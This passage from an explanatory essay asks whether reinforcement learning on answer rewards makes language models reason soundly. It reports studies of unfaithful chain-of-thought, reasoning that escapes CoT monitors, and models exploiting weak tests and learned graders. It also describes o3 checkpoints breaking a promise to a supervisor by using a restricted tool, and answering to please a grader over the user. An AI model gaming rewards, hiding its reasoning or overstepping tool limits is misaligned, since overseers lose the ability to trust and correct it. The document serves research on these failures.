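A trace can also help produce an answer without reporting everything that influenced it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave reasoning models questions with hints and found that the models often used a hint without acknowledging it. According to Boppana and colleagues, the study also found that reinforcement learning made traces more faithful at first, but the improvement stopped well short of full disclosure.

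The hints may be missing from the traces because the questions were easy. If a model can answer without a trace, the trace may be a justification written afterwards, and there is little reason to expect it to list what actually influenced the answer. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that the problem should go away when the model can't reach the answer without writing its steps.

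Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this with medical diagnosis. Qwen3-8B had to choose among ten thyroid conditions from up to 22 facts about a patient. They kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a trace. They then deleted one fact at a time, had the model write at least 1,000 traces with and without it, and compared how often it got the diagnosis right. If the rates are $p_{\text{with}}$ and $p_{\text{without}}$, the fact must have influenced at least this share of the correct responses:

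$$R = \frac{p_{\text{with}} - p_{\text{without}}}{p_{\text{with}}}$$

For example, if the model is right 50% of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it doesn't, sex influenced at least 20% of the correct diagnoses. If only 2% of the traces with correct diagnoses use sex in their reasoning, most of that influence is missing from the traces.

The actual results were close to this. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct responses on average, and a note about whether the patient might be taking thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. The model almost never used either in its written reasoning. On a second medical dataset, it also underreported the influence of sex and age.

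A fact could have influenced the answer without changing the written steps, if the model combined the two only at the end. To test this, Bürger and colleagues took traces written without the fact and added it at the point where the answer had settled, leaving the earlier steps unchanged. Adding the fact there produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine note. Most of the influence therefore came through the trace, probably because the fact made some lines of reasoning more likely than others.

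These traces were causally important but left out part of what led to the diagnosis. Their reasoning could still be valid, since a model can soundly derive a diagnosis from hormone levels even if the patient's sex made it more likely to look at those levels first. Checking the derivation can show whether the diagnosis is justified, but the trace alone isn't enough to establish why the model gave it. The results are averages, so they don't identify which traces left something out. The largest model tested had 31 billion parameters.

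### Reasoning without written steps

Models can't solve some problems without writing anything down, so on those problems the trace has to contribute something. But models can solve a quickly growing range of problems without a trace. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, measured this with mathematics problems. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems without written steps that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about six minutes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats this as part of a wider trend, and the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), says some of the changes were faster than AISI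 expected.

The answer reward doesn't seem to be the main reason models get better at reasoning without written steps. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI link this improvement to lower perplexity in the base model, meaning that it predicts text more accurately before reinforcement learning begins. Some architectural changes also help. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a forum post that collects evidence for the same link, mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. Such a network runs the same layers several times before producing a token, so it can do more steps of a calculation without writing them down.

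A model that can solve a 40-minute problem without a trace may still write one when allowed to, since written steps can make it more reliable. The AISI result shows what GPT-6 Astra can do without written steps. Measuring how much its answers depend on the traces it normally writes would take experiments like Yu and colleagues'. But the AISI result does mean that a problem's difficulty for people is becoming a poor guide to whether a model needed the steps it wrote.

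## Whether guessing, memory or faulty grading can earn the reward

The theorem behind the first view assumes that valid traces succeed more often than invalid ones. In the earlier example, where 30% of traces were valid, valid traces succeeded 90% of the time and invalid ones 20%. But the 20% is an average over all invalid traces, and some of them may use a shortcut that succeeds more often than valid reasoning.

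### A shortcut hidden in the average

Suppose the invalid 70% consists of two kinds of trace. In 10% of all traces, the model recalls a memorised answer and writes some steps around it, which succeeds 98% of the time. In the other 60%, it guesses and is right 7% of the time. Together, the invalid traces succeed at the same rate as before:

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.98 + 0.60 \times 0.07}{0.70} = 0.20$$

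The mean reward is still 0.41 and the standard deviation 0.49, so valid traces have an average advantage of +1.00. Among invalid traces, guesses average −0.69 and recalled answers +1.16. Recall therefore grows faster than valid reasoning, even though training discourages invalid traces as a whole.

To see where this leads, treat each kind of trace as a separate option whose share $p_i$ changes in proportion to its advantage. If $r_i$ is its success rate, $\mu$ the mean reward and $\sigma$ the standard deviation, then

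$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,\frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Like the earlier toy model with a separate score for every response, this is an idealised illustration. It also holds the success rates fixed.

| Stage | Valid | Recalled | Guessed | Mean reward | Advantage of valid traces | Advantage of recalled answers | Correct answers with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.41 | +1.00 | +1.16 | 66% |
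| Peak of valid traces | 66% | 31% | 3% | 0.90 | 0 | +0.27 | 66% |
| Later | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.94 | −0.17 | +0.17 | 48% |

At first, valid and recalled traces both replace guesses. But once the average reward passes 0.9, valid traces earn less than that average and their share begins to shrink, even though they succeed as often as before.

At the turning point, invalid traces also lead to correct answers 90% of the time, because nearly all the invalid traces that remain are recalled answers. The theorem's assumption was true at the start, but training made it false. Accuracy has risen from 41% to 90%, but the share of correct answers with a valid trace has returned to its starting level.

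The outcome is sensitive to small differences in success rates. If valid traces also succeeded 98% of the time, they would still outnumber recalled answers three to one and settle at 75%, but the reward would not reduce the other 25%.

### Questions that are easy to guess

How often a guess succeeds depends partly on how many answers are possible. Suppose again that 30% of traces are valid and succeed 90% of the time, and the rest are random guesses. Valid traces then have an average advantage of +1.42 with 1,000 possible answers, +0.92 with four and +0.58 with two. The 22,000 multiple-choice questions in DeepSeek-R1's training data therefore favour valid reasoning less strongly than questions with many possible answers would.

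Guessing is a bigger problem on hard multiple-choice questions. If only 2% of traces are valid and the rest guess among four options, 93% of the rewarded responses are guesses. About 72% of groups of 16 responses contain no valid trace, so any positive reinforcement in those groups rewards lucky guesses. If training returns to the same question, rewards for choosing "B" can also teach the model to memorize that answer without learning why it is correct.

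### Gains from random rewards

Accuracy can rise even when the reward contains no information about the answer. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and varied what earned the reward. The model initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500. This group, based mainly at the University of Washington, is separate from the DeepSeekMath-V2 team.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
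|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often in 64 tries | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer the untrained model often gave | 24.1 |
| Chance (a 50% probability for every response) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Their proposed explanation starts with the model's existing tendency to write Python code. It did so in 65% of its responses, although it could not run the code and had to write the output itself. Asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), for example, it wrote a short program, gave the output as 10.816653826391969 and correctly concluded $3\sqrt{13}$. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Training on the random reward gradually raised the share of responses with code to as much as 95.6%.

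Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training, so writing Python does seem to help. But it can't account for all the gains, because the model improved just as much on MATH-500 when the researchers rewarded wrong answers only if the response contained no Python.

A random reward can teach a model something even though it gives every kind of response an average advantage of zero. Shao, Li and colleagues attribute this to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far a token's probability can usefully move in one round, which on balance favours what the model was already likely to write. With a 20% limit, a token that starts at 2% and rises above 2.4% gets no further push from positive advantages, but negative ones still push it down. A token that starts at 90% can't reach its upper limit of 108%, but it can fall below its lower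 limit of 72%, where positive advantages still push it up and negative ones stop pushing it down. Rare tokens have a lower limit too, so for them the bias works in both directions.

The researchers tested this by removing clipping in three ways. None of those runs showed the same steady rise in code and accuracy within 650 steps, although some improved or got worse by chance, depending on the random seed.

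The favoured habit, starting with Python, happened to be useful for Qwen2.5-Math. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse when trained with random or wrong rewards. Telling Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to start with Python lowered its score by 21.6 points, so reinforcing that habit would not have helped it.

With correct rewards, the model used code more at first, then less as it became more accurate in ordinary language, so the two kinds of training seem to reach similar scores in different ways. Correct rewards may therefore contribute more than the remaining 7.7 points. Even so, a large rise in accuracy under answer rewards is not enough to show that the rewards selected for sound steps.

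### Memorised test problems

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offered a different explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, that Qwen had seen the test problems before. They gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and asked them to continue. The table shows how often the models reproduced the rest exactly and how often they answered the incomplete problem correctly.

| Model and test | Rest of problem reproduced | Correct answer given |
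|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0% | 1.0% |

Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B supplied the missing condition that $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power and correctly answered 7. This is very strong evidence that MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's training data, but it doesn't show whether memory caused the gains from random rewards.

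To test that, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic expressions and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved accuracy beyond what the researchers took as the base model's ceiling. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. The result fits their explanation, but the new problems are also of a different kind from those in MATH-500. A habit that helps with varied word problems may not help with long calculations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

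Some of the reported gain may also come from how the researchers measured the starting score. The base Qwen models do much worse when given input in the official chat format, which they had not learned to use. Training can recover that loss without making the models better at mathematics.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of recall inside the models. During training on wrong rewards, Qwen became better at predicting the answers to MATH-500 problems but worse at predicting the full text of the problems and answers together. Llama and OLMo became worse at both. The researchers also found that scaling certain units in Qwen's network up or down could raise or lower its performance on contaminated tests. This shows that those units affect the gains. The evidence that they retrieve memorised answers is weaker, because in these tests the researchers treated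 every question that changed from wrong to right during training as leaked, which assumes part of what they set out to show.

Other results are hard to explain by memory alone. Yan and colleagues treat two tests as contaminated, but on one of them, Minerva, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.37% of the problems from the first 60% of their text. Scores also rose slightly on LiveMathBench, their uncontaminated control, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. Yan and colleagues attribute this gain to better formatting and existing abilities. Shao, Li and colleagues report that the model still gave correct answers when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, so it can't have been reciting stored answers in those cases.

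Memory, formatting and existing habits probably all contribute. Scores are more trustworthy on tests that postdate the models' training data. On AIME 2025, one such test, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Many studies of answer rewards, including RISE and the controlled run by Yue and colleagues, used Qwen2.5 models and MATH500, where recall can inflate scores. Recall may also produce some of the unexplained jumps to a correct answer that Yuan and colleagues called miracle steps.

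### Weak tests and mistaken checkers

Guessing and recall earn the reward only when the answer is correct, but in programming a wrong answer can earn it if the tests are weak. Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts any list, and the tests try three lists. A function that stores and returns those three results passes every test but can't sort any other list. In training, it counts the same as the recalled answer in the worked example, with a success rate of 100%.

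*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) reports that models often learned to exploit such flaws without being told to, in four artificial games that each had a built-in loophole. Hubinger (2025) and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found the same behaviour in coding environments that Anthropic uses in production. Their result shows that real training environments contain loopholes a model can learn to use. It doesn't show how often a model would discover them unaided, because the researchers had first taught the model about ways to cheat.

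Checkers also reject correct answers. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, examined 226,000 responses that a widely used program had marked wrong, and found that 38.5% of these were correct. They counted a rejection as a mistake only when two language models agreed that the answer was correct, and a manual check of 200 such cases found one error. The usual causes were words in the answer, formatting, and differences in notation, such as $x > 2$ where the reference answer is $(2, \infty)$.

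During training on difficult problems, the checker rejected about 20% of responses even though they were correct. Early on, it found no correct response for half of the problems, compared with 35% for the language models. On problems where only the language models found a correct response, GRPO gave every response an advantage of zero even though some were right.

If a checker rejects correct answers equally often for valid and invalid traces, the training signal weakens but doesn't reverse. In the original example, rejecting a fifth of all correct answers would lower the average advantage of valid traces from +1.00 to about +0.83. The harm would be greater if the checker mainly rejected derived answers. A model that has memorised an answer may also have memorised the reference notation, while a derivation can end in an equivalent form that the checker doesn't recognise. Xu and colleagues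 didn't test this. But if such rejections lowered the success rate of valid traces from 90% to 72% and left that of recall at 98%, the share of valid traces would begin to shrink once the mean reward passed 0.72.

### Learning to please the grader

All these shortcuts can develop without the model representing the reward. A model can also learn to work out what its grader will reward and act on that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model trying to satisfy its grader behaves the same as one trying to do the task whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

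The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believes. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. A second copy learned the reverse. The shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the measure as

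$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $\text{rate}_f$ is how often the model shows behaviour $f$, $G_f$ means that it believes the grader prefers $f$, and $D_{\neg f}$ means that it believes the developer prefers the opposite. The researchers put these beliefs in training documents because a model that reads them in a prompt may recognise a test.

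They applied this to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without the tool.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
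| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before fine-tuning, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as the copy that was later taught that the grader rewards completion. The large gap between the two fine-tuned copies therefore comes mostly from the other one, which became honest when it was taught that the grader rewards honesty. The tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose during training across 14 coding evaluations, though more strongly on some than on others.

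Reward-seeking is different from making an invalid derivation in good faith. A model that cancels the sixes in 16/64 may be trying to answer the question but making a mathematical mistake. In another o3 transcript, the user asked for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt showed a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and returned 4. Its steps followed from what it had read, but they were aimed at satisfying the grader instead of the user.

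Reward-seeking can also produce good behaviour. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) describes a model that considers writing a program just to pass the tests, decides that a grader would probably notice, and solves the task properly. On a mathematics problem with a reliable answer check, a reward-seeking model would try to get the right answer. It might derive that answer validly, but if it believed that only the answer counted, it would have no reason to prefer a valid derivation to a lucky guess or a remembered answer.

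Variety in training may encourage reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. A trick for one set of coding tests is reinforced only when those tests come up, whereas working out what the grader rewards can earn reward in every environment. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, reached a similar result: even when reward-seeking starts out rare, enough variety can make it dominant. Sound reasoning also works across many environments, so the same argument suggests that variety should help it against narrow shortcuts such as memorised answers, though it gives no reason to expect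 the same advantage over reward-seeking.

Researchers disagree about how common reward-seeking is. Meinke, who co-authored both the o3 study and the framework, writes that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after training on answer rewards, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it is evidence that training on answer rewards doesn't always make a model reward-seeking.

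## Whether rewarding or formally checking the steps closes the gap

Rewarding correct answers can also reward lucky guesses, remembered answers and programs that merely pass their tests. To discourage these, developers can reward the steps as well, or require a proof that software can check line by line. Researchers were comparing step rewards with answer rewards before today's reasoning models existed.

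### The early comparisons

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K's school word problems. The model wrote many solutions, and a program selected some for it to learn to imitate. Some versions selected solutions with a correct answer. Others used a grader, a second model that scores solutions or steps. One grader had learned from people's marks on individual steps, and another only from whether the final answer was right. People then checked 200 solutions with correct answers from each system for faulty steps.

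| Training | Wrong answers | Correct answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Grader that learned from answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human-written solutions, then answer check | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Human-written solutions, then grader that learned from steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

At test time, each of these systems wrote 96 solutions and used a learned grader to choose one.

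The contrast Uesato and colleagues emphasise, between error rates of 12.4% and 3.8%, doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding steps. The system with the 3.8% rate had also imitated human-written solutions, and the system that imitated them and then trained on answers scored just as well. The human ratings were also noisy. The 12.4% would fall to 2.1% if an error counted only when both raters marked it, and rise to 22.8% if one rater was enough.

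The grader trained on answer labels unexpectedly agreed more closely with people's marks on the steps than with those labels. At least on school arithmetic, the grader learned to recognise many bad steps from answers alone, which gives some support to the first view.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI used harder problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They trained a grader on 800,000 human-labelled steps from 75,000 solutions to estimate the probability that each step was correct, then multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. On 234 questions from recent exams, the solution this grader scored highest out of 100 had the correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a grader trained on final answers and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer.

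This is good evidence that step labels produce better graders, but it isn't evidence that step rewards make a solver's reasoning sound. Lightman and colleagues did not train the solver by reinforcement learning, and they scored the chosen solutions only by their final answers.

DeepSeek nevertheless trained R1 without step graders. *DeepSeek-R1* cites the difficulty of judging steps, the risk that the model would exploit the grader, and the resources needed to retrain the grader. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, adds that DeepSeek found it hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning. DeepSeek had some experience to support its worry about exploitation. It used learned graders of people's preferences for general tasks, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in R1's final stage, because longer use could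 lead the model to exploit them.

### Step rewards that aim at accuracy

Much of the later work uses process rewards to raise accuracy, and some of these rewards would not penalise a correct answer reached by unsound steps. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a step grader only on responses with wrong answers. The grader finds the first error, and training gives partial credit to the steps before it. A model that properly reduces 16/64 to 1/4 but then enters 1/14 gets some credit for its good steps, while a model that cancels the sixes and enters 1/4 still gets full reward.

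The early steps of a failed attempt can be worth saving. Of 3,000 wrong responses, 88% contained at least one correct step before the first error. On 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, the model failed all 32 attempts but reached the right answer at least once when it continued from the correct beginning of a failed attempt. However, these continuations gave the model up to 1,024 more tries per problem, so a few of the successes could be luck.

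Wang, Gao and Ke (2025), in *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards*, reward a model for filling in deleted steps or putting shuffled steps back in order, then switch to rewarding correct answers. Single-try accuracy rose by a relative average of 9.86%. They measured only answers, so it is unclear whether the reasoning traces also became more valid.

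Theory doesn't settle whether step rewards are necessary even for accuracy. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that learning from outcomes takes at most polynomially more data than learning from steps as the number of steps grows, if the data cover good solutions well enough. Liu and colleagues study a case where the model rarely finds a correct path. In their simplified problem with $H$ steps, the number of samples needed grows at least as fast as $2^H/H$ with answer rewards and at most in proportion to $H$ with their method, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 20 steps, these expressions give about 52,000 and 20.

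*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* also proves that a step's advantage, meaning how much it improves the expected outcome, can serve as an optimal process reward. But this reward doesn't measure whether the step is valid. If a model has a 50% chance of simplifying 16/64 correctly, and cancelling the sixes raises that to 95%, this invalid step earns a large positive reward.

A small experiment shows that accuracy and validity can move in opposite directions. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K using GRPO. Their process reward was the share of steps whose result matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for very long traces.

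| Reward | Correct answers (1,319 questions) | Valid traces (45 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1% | 56% |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% |

According to the paper's abstract, the process reward led to more valid steps, but the results for whole traces show the reverse. Models rewarded only for steps wrote long traces that often contradicted themselves, which makes sense because each matching number earned credit whether or not it followed from the previous line. The difference between 22% and 40% is only eight traces and could be chance, but the difference between 22% and 60% is much harder to explain that way. A small weight on the answer may therefore have helped keep the trace coherent.

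### Marking schemes for each problem

Yuan and colleagues designed a process reward specifically to prevent unsound successes. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, they gave every training problem its own marking scheme, or rubric:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved each problem, and the researchers dropped those where its answer disagreed with the reference.
2. Gemini wrote a rubric for each remaining problem. The rubric had to accept any valid method but penalise unchecked conditions, generalisation from a few cases and unexplained jumps.
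3. Gemini used the rubrics to mark sample solutions from 0 to 10.
4. A 4-billion-parameter grader learned to reproduce those marks.
5. The grader's mark, divided by 10, replaced the answer reward in training a solver of the same size.

The rubrics made the grader better at spotting correct answers with flawed reasoning. Its F1 score was 0.69, compared with 0.38 for a general step grader and 0.55 for a model that knew only which kinds of flaw to look for. But 17.6% of the solutions it gave full marks still had flawed reasoning.

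On AIME 2024, the model trained with the answer reward produced at least one correct and apparently sound solution in 1,024 attempts for 26.7% of problems (about 8 of 30). The model trained with rubrics did so for 62.6% (about 19). The mix of flaws also changed.

| Flaw in a solution with a correct answer | Answer reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle step (an unexplained jump to the answer) | 175 | 50 |
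| Neglected precondition | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumption | 213 | 167 |
| Error that doesn't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

Unexplained jumps fell by 71%, but harmless errors became more common. Yuan and colleagues attribute the increase to longer solutions with more rechecks, which give a model more chances to make mistakes.

Human readers found a much smaller overall improvement. They judged the reasoning flawed in 153 of 457 correct answers (33%) from the model trained on rubrics, compared with 38% for the model trained on answers, a difference that could be due to chance. Because the readers also counted harmless errors, training on rubrics may still have shifted the flaws from serious to minor. But the result is little evidence that it removed most flawed traces.

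Gemini wrote the rubrics, marked the examples and judged the AIME results, so it might have favoured the model trained on its own standards. The comparison with human readers shows no sign of this, as Gemini rejected about 17% of the sound solutions from each model. A bigger uncertainty is whether some of the gain came from Gemini's mathematical knowledge rather than from rewarding sound steps. Each rubric contains information from a stronger model about how to solve the problem, whereas an answer reward contains only the result.

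The method also needs problems that Gemini can already solve. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this limit and warn that a fixed grader may undervalue new but valid methods as the solver improves.

### Rewarding traces that matter to the answer

Yu and colleagues aimed at different properties: whether the answer depends on the trace (causal importance) and whether a reader could reach an answer from it (sufficiency). They took eight tasks on which both scores had ended near zero and asked o3-mini, a stronger model, to explain each step as if teaching a student. They first trained the model to imitate these traces, leaving out the final answers, and then trained it on answer rewards as usual. The figures below are approximate values at the end of training.

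| Example traces | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Even a few examples made a large difference, and the scores kept rising during the reinforcement learning that followed. Rewarding correct answers apparently maintained the good habit once the examples had established it, although it had not produced the habit without them. Accuracy also improved, from about 30% without examples to roughly 50–63% with the larger sets.

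Yu and colleagues then tried a remedy that needs no example traces. They added a trace's causal importance or sufficiency to its answer reward:

$$r = r_{\text{answer}} + \alpha\,\text{SR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = r_{\text{answer}} + \beta\,\text{CIR}$$

With $\alpha$ or $\beta$ set to 1, accuracy stayed about the same as with the answer reward alone. Rewarding either property generally improved the other too. On tasks where the model initially got almost no answers right, the added rewards did not reliably help it solve more problems.

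A model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its trace, since the reader would then have everything it needed to solve the problem itself. To test this, Yu and colleagues deleted any restatement of the question before scoring. The gains remained, so copying doesn't explain them. But neither reward measures whether the steps are valid.

### When the grader becomes the target

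A learned grader gives the model something new to exploit. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that did this while learning to write critiques. The process reward measured how well its critiques matched human ones. When the measure counted only how many of the human points the model covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. A more balanced measure worked for a while, but later in training the process reward kept rising while the reward for correct verdicts fell. The model had learned to repeat the same critique. The researchers then instructed the program that compared critiques to check for repetition first.

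A model can likewise learn to write steps that only look sound. The earlier example with recalled answers shows how. Valid traces gave the correct answer 90% of the time and traces with recalled answers 98%, so rewarding correct answers eventually favoured recall. Suppose a trace earns the reward only if a grader also approves its steps, and the grader approves 90% of valid traces and 20% of recalled ones. The average reward is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for valid traces and 0.98 × 0.2 ≈ 0.20 for recalled ones, so training now favours valid reasoning.

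But the 20% is an average. If some recalled answers come with polished steps that the grader approves 95% of the time, those traces earn 0.93, more than valid ones. In this example, any style of false derivation that passes more than about 83% of the time earns more than valid reasoning. Such a style may become dominant during training even if it is very rare at first.

Yuan and colleagues' results show no sign that rubric training made the model's errors harder to detect. Gemini caught 152 of the 153 flawed solutions that people found in the model's work. Still, the model trained for only 200 steps, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and Gemini is a stronger judge than the small grader that supplied the reward. Retraining the verifier as the solver improves, as in DeepSeekMath-V2, should help, but only with errors that a person or another system eventually finds.

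### What a proof checker guarantees

Persuasive writing doesn't help a proof pass a formal proof checker. In Lean, a person or a model writes the definitions, statement and proof in a formal language, and a small core program accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. A valid formal proof therefore always earns the reward and an invalid one never does, which is the ideal case in Wen and colleagues' theorem ($\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$).

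This guarantee covers the formal proof of the formal statement. A user still has to check that the file adds no unwanted assumptions, that it doesn't use Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and that the statement means what its author intended. Even a statement in elementary arithmetic can mean something unintended. Unless told otherwise, Lean treats the numbers in 12/24 as natural numbers and discards the remainder when dividing them, so 12/24 equals 0.

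| Statement | Numbers treated as | Can Lean prove it? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/64 = 1/4 | Fractions | Yes | It is true |
| 12/24 = 1/4 | Fractions | No | 12/24 is 1/2 |
| 12/24 = 1/4 | Natural numbers | Yes | Both sides are 0 |

The proof in the last row is valid, but someone who wanted to know about fractions would draw a false conclusion from it.

As with DeepSeekMath-V2's written proofs, a valid formal proof doesn't show that the reasoning before it was sound, and rewarding only the proof doesn't constrain that reasoning. The theorem holds either way, but the soundness of the reasoning matters to anyone who wants to trust the same model on a question without a formal proof.

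Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLogic*, try to check the reasoning more directly. Their model must argue for each of three possible answers to a logic question, "true", "false" and "unknown", before choosing one. It writes Lean proofs for the "true" and "false" arguments where it can. Each argument has its own reward, based on its verdict, its consistency and whether Lean accepts its proof. This reward applies only to that argument's tokens, so a valid proof can be rewarded even if the final answer is wrong.

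For Qwen3-8B, the separate rewards raised accuracy from 92.7% to 93.7% on 1,700 questions, a small gain that may be due to chance. Swapping the rewards for the "true" and "false" arguments lowered accuracy to 72.8%, so giving each argument its own reward matters. The full system reached 96.5% by also using Lean's error messages to repair failed proofs.

Those repairs raised the share of accepted proofs from 42.3% to 76.4% and the share of acceptable translations into Lean from 58.0% to 99.6%. However, a translation that Lean accepts may still differ in meaning from the English. Chen and colleagues report the accuracy of the answers but not how often the informal arguments were sound. An accepted proof may also come after several failed ones, so its acceptance shows only that the model eventually found a valid argument.

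### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems, and withdrew three within 24 hours (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Some results were checked more thoroughly than others, and OpenAI warned in its introduction that results without formal proofs might contain errors (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026).

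According to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, a single sign error caused all three withdrawals. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and affected two others that relied on a related construction. The article doesn't mention whether the three manuscripts had Lean code. They probably had no complete formal proof of their main results, because such a proof would have established those results despite an error in the written argument. Any code they had must have covered only part of the argument, or a different statement.

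OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Some changes repaired flaws in proofs that a formal check could have caught. Others corrected statements or clarified assumptions, and a proof checker can easily miss such problems. The three withdrawals out of 722 don't establish an error rate, because outside mathematicians can't have read most of the collection in a day.

### Questions that Lean cannot settle

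Lean can check a claim only after someone has stated the claim and its premises precisely. Some mathematics isn't ready for this because no one has yet formalised the definitions it uses, but more work would fix that. A programmer can state exactly what a sorting function must do (return the same items in order), but there is no comparable statement of what makes a program pleasant to use.

Even within logic, VeriLogic has no formal check for the argument behind an answer of "unknown". To justify that answer, the model has to show that the premises establish neither the claim nor its opposite. A proof would need two situations in which the premises are true, one where the claim is also true and one where it is false. A failed search for a proof of the claim or its opposite isn't enough.

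In medicine, law and most of science, the premises are often in dispute. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) treats it as an open question whether even ordinary step-by-step supervision will carry over from mathematics to medicine, law, language and biology, because errors in mathematics are relatively unambiguous. Lean could check that a diagnosis follows from a set of rules and test results, but not that the rules suit the patient. In the violin problem, it could check that adding mass lowers a resonance frequency in a given set of equations, but we would need measurements to tell whether those equations describe a real mute on a real bridge.
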